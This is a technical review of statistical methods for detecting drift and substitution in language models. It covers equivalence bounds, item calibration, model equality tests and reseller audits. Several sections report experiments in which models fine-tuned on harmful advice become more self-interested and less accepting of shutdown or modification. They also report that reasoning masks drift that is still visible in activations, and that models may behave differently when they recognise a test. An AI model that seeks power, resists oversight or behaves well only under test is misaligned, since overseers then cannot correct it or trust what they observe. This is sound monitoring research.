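| Drop to detect | 5% of items flip | 10% flip | One in three flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 26,200 |
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 104,700 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items. A tester can estimate f from earlier updates, or get a lower limit on it from a null test. Leaving out items that never flip can save effort.

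Miller works through an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new suites should have at least 1,000. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores but mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1/12 and the test needs about 730 questions. The advice is still reasonable for differences of around 3 points, but a suite of 1,000 questions would usually miss a 1-point decline.

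Many behavioural suites are much smaller. With Kaplan's 30 questions on self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a reasoning model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and 8 to 11 points for a model that gave it about 63% of the time. With a separate set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so a 10-point fall in the refusal rate would probably not have been statistically significant.

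Low power also makes statistically significant changes look too large. With 100 flips in 1,000 items, an observed drop must be at least 1.8 points to be significant in a one-sided test. If the true drop is 1 point, every significant drop will therefore be larger than the true one. Kaplan chose to study self-interest because it had shown one of the clearest shifts in a preliminary run, where it fell by about 18 points. On new questions it fell by 12 points. A tester who finds a surprising drop in one of many categories should expect a smaller drop on new questions too.

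### From "no change found" to "no change larger than x"

Suppose an update causes 52 losses and 48 gains on 1,000 items. Accuracy drops by 0.4 points, with a p-value of 0.38. It would be wrong to report that accuracy is unchanged, because the 90% confidence interval for the drop runs from −1.2 to 2.0 points. A real decline of 1.5 points could have produced this result.

An equivalence bound states how large a change the data leave open. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval:

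$$x = |\hat{\delta}| + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

Here the observed drop is 0.4 points and the standard error is 1.0, so x is about 2.0 and the tester can report "no change larger than 2 points". The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the claim requires two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall of more than x and one to rule out a rise of more than x. With the standard error for separate samples, the same data would support only "no change larger than 4 points".

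To claim that two versions are equivalent, the tester should choose an acceptable margin beforehand and then check that the interval lies inside it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives this as a general recipe, along with a one-sided form called non-inferiority, which requires only that the new version isn't worse by more than the margin. A bound calculated afterwards is still informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses its bounds to state which effects the data exclude, without claiming equivalence, and treats a result as inconclusive if the bound is too wide to be useful.

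*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) set its margin in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, as the smallest difference of practical interest. A model judge rated replies to 220 prompts. A 4-bit version of the model was equivalent to the original within that margin. A 3-bit version was not, and it lost 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. A bound on an overall average is therefore weak evidence about any one category, which needs its own bound and enough items to make that bound narrow.

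Another possible margin is the model's own variation between runs. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) calls a compressed model "task-lossless" if its benchmark accuracy stays within the original model's run-to-run range. This margin is convenient, but it is looser for noisier models and smaller benchmarks. A systematic loss within the margin also matters more than random variation of the same size, because it does not average out over millions of requests.

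All these bounds rely on a normal approximation, which can fail on small suites. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals instead. In its simulations, nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy on 100 items contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and paired intervals were also too narrow on small samples. In the extreme case, a suite of 20 items shows no flips, so the estimated standard error and the bound are both zero. A model that flips on 14% of such items would still produce this result in one run out of 20.

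### Significant changes and important ones

With enough items, almost any update will produce a significant result. If 10% of a million items flip, the standard error of the change in score is 0.03 percentage points, so a drop of 0.1 points is more than three standard errors from zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes this point about its own set of more than 11,000 paired trials, and reports the tightest bound on the effect that the data support instead of only testing whether the effect differs from zero.

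A change can also be statistically significant and still fall inside an equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points. The margin was 10 points, so the paper calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". That conclusion depends on the margin. Ten points is generous, and a company serving Korean customers might well care about a gap of nearly five.

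A statistical test can't determine the margin, because the margin depends on how much harm a failure does and what the update offers in return. A company might accept a 0.8-point loss of accuracy on general questions from a model that is much cheaper to run, as Kübler and colleagues allow. A 0.8-point rise in how often a model recommends a dangerous dose would be alarming. A tester can help with either decision by reporting the size of the change and its confidence interval along with the p-value.

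## Choosing and calibrating items to detect change

Choosing better items is often a more efficient way to gain statistical power than adding more. An item that both versions of a model always get right, or both always get wrong, takes as much compute to run as any other but provides no evidence of a change.

### Why items that never flip add no power

The power of a paired test depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true drop in accuracy, δ, divided by its standard error. With N items, of which a share f flip, the ratio is

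$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{f/N}} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{f}}$$

Now suppose the tester removes every item on which the two versions agree. Only Nf items remain, and all of them flip. The same net losses now fall on fewer items, so the drop grows to δ/f, and the new ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}' = \frac{\delta}{f}\sqrt{Nf} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{f}} = \mathrm{SNR}$$

In the earlier example of 60 losses and 40 gains on 1,000 items, counting only the 100 items that flipped makes both the drop and its standard error ten times larger, so their ratio is still 2.

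Nobody knows in advance which items will flip, so Kübler and colleagues tried to predict it from random variation. They had the small Llama model answer the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro ten times, at a temperature high enough to flip about 20% of the answers in each run. On 5,604 questions, the result never changed. They removed those and counted how many flips remained for two compressed versions of the model:

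| Compressed version | Flips on all questions | Flips after trimming | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 | 2,116 | 86% |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,864 | 1,662 | 89% |

The reported number of remaining questions is 6,807, although subtraction gives 6,428. By either count, the suite lost nearly half its questions and kept most of the useful ones. If trimming removes losses and gains in equal proportion and keeps a share s of the flips, the signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by √s, which is a drop of 6% to 7% here.

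The screening took about 120,000 replies and saves about 5,600 in each later run, so it takes roughly 21 runs to recoup the replies it used. Screening therefore makes sense for a company that tests many compressed versions, but not for someone who wants to check one update.

### What a trimmed suite no longer measures

A trimmed suite exaggerates how much a model has changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten replies to each. On 1,348 questions, both versions were always right or both were always wrong. Of the other 652 questions, 560 changed by more than Cacioli's estimate of the noise. That is 86% of the questions that would remain if the 1,348 were trimmed, but only 28% of the full benchmark. Accuracy on the trimmed suite also doesn't show how well the model ordinarily performs, because the easy questions that it reliably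 answers are missing.

If results on the removed questions don't change, a tester can calculate the change on the whole set. For example, a 3-point drop on 6,428 of 12,032 questions is a 1.6-point drop on all of them. But that assumption is risky, because a question that a model gets wrong 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of being answered correctly ten times in a row. In Kübler and colleagues' trial, the removed questions accounted for 356 of the 4-bit model's flips.

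Random variation in a model's answers is a plausible guide to the effects of compression, which slightly disturbs the model's arithmetic, but it may be a poor guide to the effects of an update that teaches the model something new. In Cacioli's data, Qwen 2.5 was always right or always wrong on 1,716 questions. Qwen 3 scored differently on 368 of them, though in some cases by only one reply in ten. A tester who had kept only the questions on which Qwen 2.5's results varied would have discarded those 368, more than half of the 652 questions that turned out to be informative.

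Items that a model always gets right are also good for detecting a collapse. In the earlier study of compression, Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen model got the top rating on every arithmetic problem. The 3-bit version's loss on these problems was too small to detect, but a version that skipped almost half the layers lost 1.24 points out of seven.

The best items also differ from model to model. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, so a stronger model needs harder items. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) screened public benchmarks by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 30 questions from each benchmark, ten times per question. They counted a question as useful if at least one model got it right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 2 of the 30 MMLU-Pro questions qualified,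 compared with 8 from GPQA Diamond and 21 from the hard part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. MMLU-Pro works well for detecting changes in a small Llama model but is nearly useless for these GPT models.

Xu and Wu then took 900 questions from three of the more informative benchmarks and asked each one 50 times. Results changed reliably on between 12% and 24% of the questions with each upgrade, though they warn that these rates apply only to benchmarks chosen because their scores could still rise or fall. The size of the change also depended on the scoring rule. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when surface formatting did not count.

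Designers of health questionnaires face the same conflict between sensitivity and coverage. *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* (Hankins, 2008) describes a standard framework that separates questionnaires for tracking change from those for telling people apart. *Responsiveness of five condition-specific and generic outcome assessment instruments for chronic pain* notes that more comprehensive measures are often less sensitive in specific areas.

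A tester can get much of both by keeping a random sample of the removed items. Let the full set of N items contain N₁ sensitive items and N₂ items that never flipped in screening. If the accuracy changes on the two groups are δ₁ and δ₂, the change on the full set is

$$\delta = \frac{N_1}{N}\,\delta_1 + \frac{N_2}{N}\,\delta_2$$

The sensitive items provide most of the statistical power, while the sample of removed items tests the assumption that the removed items don't change. If none of 300 sampled items changes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the removed items changed.

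### Building a battery for disposition

Kaplan applied this kind of calibration to behaviour instead of accuracy. Each question begins as a stem, such as whether the model would accept its operator shutting it down. Another model wrote six paraphrases of each stem in two of the three batteries:

| Battery | Prompts | Aligned answer | Answers that count as not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 30 stems, 6 paraphrases each | Declines resources or power beyond what the task needs | Seeks them, or hedges |
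| Oversight | 30 stems, 6 paraphrases each | Accepts being stopped or modified | Refuses, or accepts with conditions |
| Harmful requests | 35 single questions from HarmBench, a public test | Refuses | Complies |

Kaplan reviewed every stem against written criteria. One was that no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer is aligned, but only Kaplan judged whether a stem met it. The check on the automatic scorer was also limited. Kaplan labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60, and the scorer agreed with them 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. The scorer did worse when the tested model misunderstood the question, for example by answering as if it were about the user, because the scorer still had to choose a category. Leaving out replies that took no position removed up to 30% of the paired replies for one model, but the main results barely changed.

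The prompts also look like tests. Two model judges gave them an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Among the self-interest questions, answers to those that looked more like tests didn't drift more or less than answers to the others. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but it is weak evidence about a model that deliberately behaves well when it recognises a test.

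### Readings when nothing has changed

For the null test, Kaplan ran every prompt twice on each of 40 configurations, each a particular set of weights with particular settings. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, with an average difference of 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 configurations, which is the number of false alarms expected by chance. Oversight had one false alarm and harmful requests had none.

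Running a model twice in one session misses some sources of noise. Results for the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, so a tester who compares results from different weeks also needs null tests that span different days and machines.

Kaplan scored some replies twice to find out where the noise came from, and compared the disagreements between the two scorings with those between the two runs. In the self-interest comparisons, the scorer accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. Even at 16%, making the scorer perfectly consistent would shrink the standard error by only about 8%, while doubling the number of questions would shrink it by 29%. But this analysis can't detect the scorer's biases, because a scorer that makes the same mistake every time adds no noise.

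The smallest drift that each battery could detect with 80% power varied widely:

| Model and comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on, two fine-tuned versions | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off, fine-tuned against unmodified | 6.5 points | 8.6 points | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned against unmodified | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |

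A change is harder to detect with the self-interest battery when the model starts near the top of the scale. Qwen with reasoning on gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and Llama gives it 63% of the time. If an update halved the odds of an aligned answer, Qwen would fall to about 90% and Llama to 46%. Qwen's answers vary less, which makes small drops easier to detect, but Llama's drop would still be 1.7 times as large relative to the noise in a single reply. A tester would therefore need nearly three times as many replies to detect the drop in Qwen. For this reason, Kaplan recommends writing questions on which the model starts away from both ends of the scale.

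A null test can also check the test software. In the compression study, Kaplan included speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as the full model's, apart from rounding, so a measured difference points to a fault in the software. This check caught two bugs that would otherwise have looked like quality losses.

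Null tests alone can't show that a suite detects real changes, since a scorer that gave every reply the same mark would pass them all. The compression study therefore included two positive controls, damaged versions of Qwen whose losses Kaplan had already measured. The suite detected both losses and ranked them correctly. It measured them at 1.07 and 1.67 points on the seven-point scale, well above the predicted 0.59 and 1.05, partly because the new test included harder problems. A positive control is therefore evidence of sensitivity only for prompts and settings similar to those it used.

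### Planted changes of known size

For the drift study, Kaplan made the positive controls by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Every version trained on the same questions for the same length of time, so only the harmful share differed. This training can cause emergent misalignment, so it should affect answers that have nothing to do with medicine. The drifts below are in percentage points, relative to a version trained only on correct advice:

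| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning: self-interest drift | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen without reasoning: self-interest drift | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama: self-interest drift | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen without reasoning: oversight drift | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |
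| Qwen with reasoning: harmful answers to new medical questions | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen without reasoning: harmful answers to new medical questions | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift in self-interest until harmful answers made up 90% of the training data. At 75%, the equivalence bound was 3 points, excluding variation between servers. The same weights had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. Llama has no reasoning phase, and its results resemble Qwen's with reasoning off.

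The 30-point figure is rough, since the same version drifted by 21 and 23 points in two later experiments without reasoning. When it did its own reasoning, it never drifted by more than about 5 points, far less than in any of those three results.

Risky financial advice had a similar effect on Llama, with a 41-point drift compared with prudent advice. With reasoning on, Qwen drifted only 6 points, and the drift was no longer significant once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

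The measured change also depends on which model is used as the reference. Even training on correct advice made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Comparing against the version trained on correct advice isolates the effect of the harmful content but misses this drop in refusals. A company that wants to know whether its fine-tuned model is as safe as the original should compare it with the original.

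Both models are small and open, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan introduced every change deliberately. The experiments show that the batteries can detect this kind of drift, but provider updates to large commercial models may cause changes that none of the three batteries covers.

### Why the reasoning setting belongs in the result

A ceiling effect explains some, but not most, of the difference between Qwen's results with reasoning on and off. Reasoning makes every version more aligned, which leaves less room for them to differ. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful answers reduced the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of about 5. The same reduction with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned rate from 97% to about 84%, a 12-point drop, but the measured drop was about 1 point.

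Very little reasoning hid most of the drift. When Kaplan capped the 75% version's reasoning at 256 tokens, the drift fell from 21 points to 5, even though the cap cut off most of the reasoning before it was finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots, or of one repeated sentence, reduced the drift from 23 points to 15. Merely having a reasoning phase could therefore reduce the drift, but only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

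The model did not seem to reason its way to a selfish answer and then conceal it. This pattern appeared in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version. Kaplan suggests either that the fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect again. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help test the first idea.

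A tester who changes the reasoning setting between two runs could mistake the effect of the setting for drift, or miss real drift. Testers should therefore use the same setting for both versions and report it. Those who may later shorten or switch off reasoning to save money should also test with it off.

The treatment of unfinished replies also needs to stay the same. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and had the model answer, a drift of about 4 points became detectable in the 75% version. Running out of tokens was itself a sign of change. The unmodified model almost never did, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, and the fully harmful version on 40%. Counting these failures requires no judge, but it can't show whether a change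 is harmful.

### Comparing answers with internal readings

With access to a model's weights, a tester can also look for drift in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Kaplan used a method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They give a model instructions that encourage a trait, such as power-seeking, and instructions that discourage it. The difference between the average activations, h̄⁺ and h̄⁻, defines a direction d for that trait. They then run 115 neutral prompts before and after fine-tuning and measure how far the average activation has moved along that direction:

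$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert}, \qquad \Delta s = (\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}) \cdot d$$

When 75% of the training advice was harmful, Qwen's internal power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way from the version trained on correct advice to the fully harmful version. With reasoning off, its self-interested behaviour had also drifted 71% of the way. This is good evidence that the change was present in the weights while the answers with reasoning on looked normal. The two measures matched less closely for Llama, where the internal reading had moved 94% of the way and the behaviour 61%.

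Internal readings are sensitive to harmless changes too. Correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested, and this shift was roughly double the additional shift from harmful advice. Nghiem and colleagues found two fine-tuned Llama models that had moved almost the same distance along the main direction of drift, although one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. They could distinguish the two by considering all seven traits together. A large shift in one reading is a reason to run behavioural tests, but it doesn't prove harm.

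### Why one overall score missed the change

Before writing the final batteries, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of alignment together on 47 stems, with reasoning on. The fully harmful version of Qwen scored 2.6 points lower overall than the unmodified model (95% interval for the difference: −8.2 to +2.4). Self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16, although the fall in oversight was only borderline significant. Someone looking only at the overall score would have concluded that little had changed.

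Averaging dilutes a change concentrated in a few dimensions. If the seven dimensions counted equally and the other five stayed the same, falls of 18 and 16 points would lower the overall score by about 5 points, which is still inside the interval. Adding more dimensions that didn't change would make the overall drop even smaller.

Separate scores solve this problem, but they produce more false alarms, as any set of several tests does. Kaplan therefore wrote new stems for the two dimensions that had moved and reported only the results from those. The new stems also showed a drop in self-interest, though a smaller one. With reasoning on, the evidence for a change in oversight remained weak.

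## Detecting any change in a model's outputs

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed doesn't need questions with right answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for random numbers, letters, colours and the like, in four languages. For a typical prompt, 71% of a model's replies were the same answer, and the most common answer differed from model to model. If an endpoint mostly answers 42 in May and 37 in June, something behind it has probably changed. But 37 is as good a random number as 42, so the replies can't show whether the model has got worse.

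### "Changed" and "worse"

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical test to check whether a model has changed. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a trusted reference gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the endpoint under test. The hypothesis is that P and Q are equal for every prompt the tester uses. To look for drift, the tester uses earlier replies from the same endpoint as the reference.

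Whether the model has got worse depends on much less. Given a scoring rule L, only the difference in expected score matters:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[L]$$

If P and Q are equal, Δ is zero for every scoring rule, so unchanged outputs guarantee unchanged scores on those prompts. But Δ can also be zero when the outputs have changed, as it was for the compressed model whose losses and gains balanced exactly, even though a third of its scores had changed. A difference between P and Q also doesn't show whether Δ is positive or negative. When the output is a random number, there is no sensible L.

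Prompts unrelated to an update can still detect it, because most updates alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its replies to almost any prompt. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 coding examples. After a single pass through those examples, their test detected the change more than half the time, even though it used only continuations of Wikipedia passages.

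### Comparing samples of text

Model equality testing compares whole passages. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, it works as follows:

1. Take 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and ask for a continuation of up to 50 tokens, at temperature 1.
2. Collect an average of ten continuations per fragment from the reference and ten from the endpoint.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same fragment, count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count k.
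4. Compare the average k for pairs from the same source with the average k for pairs from different sources:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

5. Draw two samples from the reference many times, or shuffle the real replies between the two groups, and recalculate. The p-value is the share of these trials in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one.

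MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If two continuations from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different sources agree at 10, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4, before scaling. If the sources are identical, the MMD's expected value is zero.

Counting matches position by position can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, the MMD between them is zero because each word is equally common at each position. The advantage of counting this way is that the test works with few samples. A stricter comparison that counted only identical passages might find no matches among ten continuations.

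With ten continuations per fragment, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized or watermarked (given a slight statistical bias that lets a provider recognise its own text later). It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's open Llama models. Replies from eleven of the endpoints differed detectably from those of the published weights.

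They also checked whether a larger distance meant a larger difference in accuracy. On HumanEval's programming problems, the MMD accounted for 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy difference between two sources (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of sources were far apart even though both sources failed nearly every problem. In one pair, one source wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish. A large MMD is therefore weak evidence of a large loss of quality, and it doesn't show which source is better.

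### Averaging log probabilities

Each reply shows only the tokens sampled from the model. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. In the one-letter test described earlier, Chauvin and colleagues use the log probabilities for the first token of the reply.

Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because of the rounding and batching effects that also make replies vary at temperature zero. The method therefore compares averages. Let ā_i⁽¹⁾ be the average log probability of token i over N requests in one period, ā_i⁽²⁾ the average over N requests in a later period, and n the number of tokens that appear in either. The test statistic is

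$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.3 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the two periods to compute the p-value.

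### TinyChange: 290 altered models

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a collection of deliberately altered models, to compare detection methods. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. They fine-tuned some variants on 1 to 512 real chatbot conversations, removed between a thousandth and all of the weights in others, and added random noise to the remaining variants. Each test compared ten replies per prompt from the original with ten from a variant.

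The detection score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Prompts | Detection score (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | The letter "x", one token in reply | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
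| Algebra test from MMLU | 100 questions, five tokens each | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Text comparison | 25 fragments, 50 tokens each | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, a tester needs ten hours to collect the new replies for one comparison.

The algebra test is an ordinary task suite, and it did nearly as well as the log probabilities, with intervals that mostly overlap. One likely reason is that Chauvin and colleagues averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question instead of comparing average scores, so a gain on one question couldn't cancel a loss on another. A tester whose suite already collects several replies per question can calculate the same statistic without collecting more.

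Log probabilities had a clearer advantage when the changes were small. They reached a detection score of 0.9 when about 0.1% of a model's weights were removed. The algebra test reached that score when about 6% were removed, and the text comparison when half were removed. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less than full fine-tuning does.

The algebra test's good result may not carry over to other settings. In a later experiment with nine models and many smaller changes, the same team found that the test detected fine-tuning poorly and did worse than text comparison.

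### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, over more than four months. They compared each run of 24 replies with the 24 before it, and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but this rule ignores changes far larger than that.

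It still flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models. The published weights of these models stay the same, so the provider presumably did something, such as serving a different version or changing the software. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 detections were real, or how many changes the rule missed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which makes the detections more plausible but doesn't confirm any of them.

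At least one alarm was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Only 164 (23%) of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only the text of the reply. The test uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice.

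To see why ties help, take two candidate tokens whose scores differ by g. At temperature T, the probability of the leading token is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose an update raises g by 0.05. At T = 1, a tie moves only from 50% to 51.2%, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At T = 0.01, the same tie moves from 50% to 99.3%. But if the leading token was already ahead by 2, its probability at T = 0.01 stays at practically 100%, and the update has no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if one token leads.

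Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, although they should otherwise almost never occur. When there is a tie, small variations between requests can change which option the model picks. Border inputs are therefore easy to find. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collects three new replies to each.

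The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each token. If two tokens were equally common and one has disappeared, the distance is 0.5. With only three new replies, an unchanged model that chooses evenly between two tokens will give the same token every time in a quarter of cases. The chance that this happens on all five border inputs is about 1 in 1,000, which is why the method averages over several prompts.

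On the harder version of TinyChange, border inputs had a detection score of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Text comparison at temperature zero came closest among the other text-only methods, with 0.88 at $67 a year.

Border inputs are also common in practice. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that reason before answering. They excluded expensive endpoints, so the share may be different among the most capable models. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work as a border input for another, so the tester has to search again for each new model.

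A separate trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was independently confirmed by Together AI's changelog, which had announced that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The trial counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have missed a fault that the provider fixed sooner.

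### Checking a reseller

The same tests can compare a reseller with the original provider. Resellers, also called relays, sell access to models that other companies run, and can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues test for this with five prompts that ask for a choice from a fixed set, such as a number, letter or colour. For each model, they collected 1,000 replies to each prompt from a trusted endpoint. An audit then takes 50 replies per prompt from the reseller, 250 in all.

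A chi-squared test compares the two sets of answers to each prompt. The five p-values go into a formula that gives great weight to very small ones:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. One revealing prompt is therefore enough to detect a substitution, even if the claimed model and its substitute answer the other four alike.

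Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. Even for the hardest pair, the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models whose costs they examined, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. More than 99.5% of decisions for these four were correct, but a test that always reported a substitution would score 94%, because there were 15 dishonest cases for every honest one. The average p-values of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for honest endpoints are better evidence that false alarms were rare.

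The test is much less reliable when the reseller serves the right model with different settings. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, use lower case, choose evenly or return its answer in a structured format, the test rejected it in at least 99% of audits. They acknowledge that the test can't distinguish a substitute model from a change in the serving system.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with model equality testing. With matching settings, the test wrongly flagged 1 of 16 unchanged models. Across six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents, it caught all 60 substitutions but also flagged 29 of the 30 cases where the model was the right one. Those 29 flags are false positives when checking whether a reseller has cheated, but correct detections for a tester who wants to know whether the replies have changed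 in any way.

Fang and colleagues designed their own test to ignore such settings. It uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the genuine model answers consistently, including those it always gets wrong in the same way. In the same trials, the test detected all 60 substitutions with no false positives. It then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six real reselling platforms, though they treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof. This kind of test would be poor at detecting an update that made a model more flattering, because the model's answers to factual questions could stay the same.

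Passing a model equality test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which uses the test on resellers, warns that it covers only the samples evaluated. A reseller that recognises an auditor's prompts could also send those prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

### Changes that leave the first token alone

If a provider shortened a model's replies by making it more likely to stop, without changing how they begin, a test of the first token would miss the change but a word count would reveal it. Tests of the first token also have trouble with models that reason before they answer. Two endpoints in the border-input study hid the reasoning, so Chauvin and colleagues couldn't see the first token the model produced. Bruckner had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning can't be turned off.

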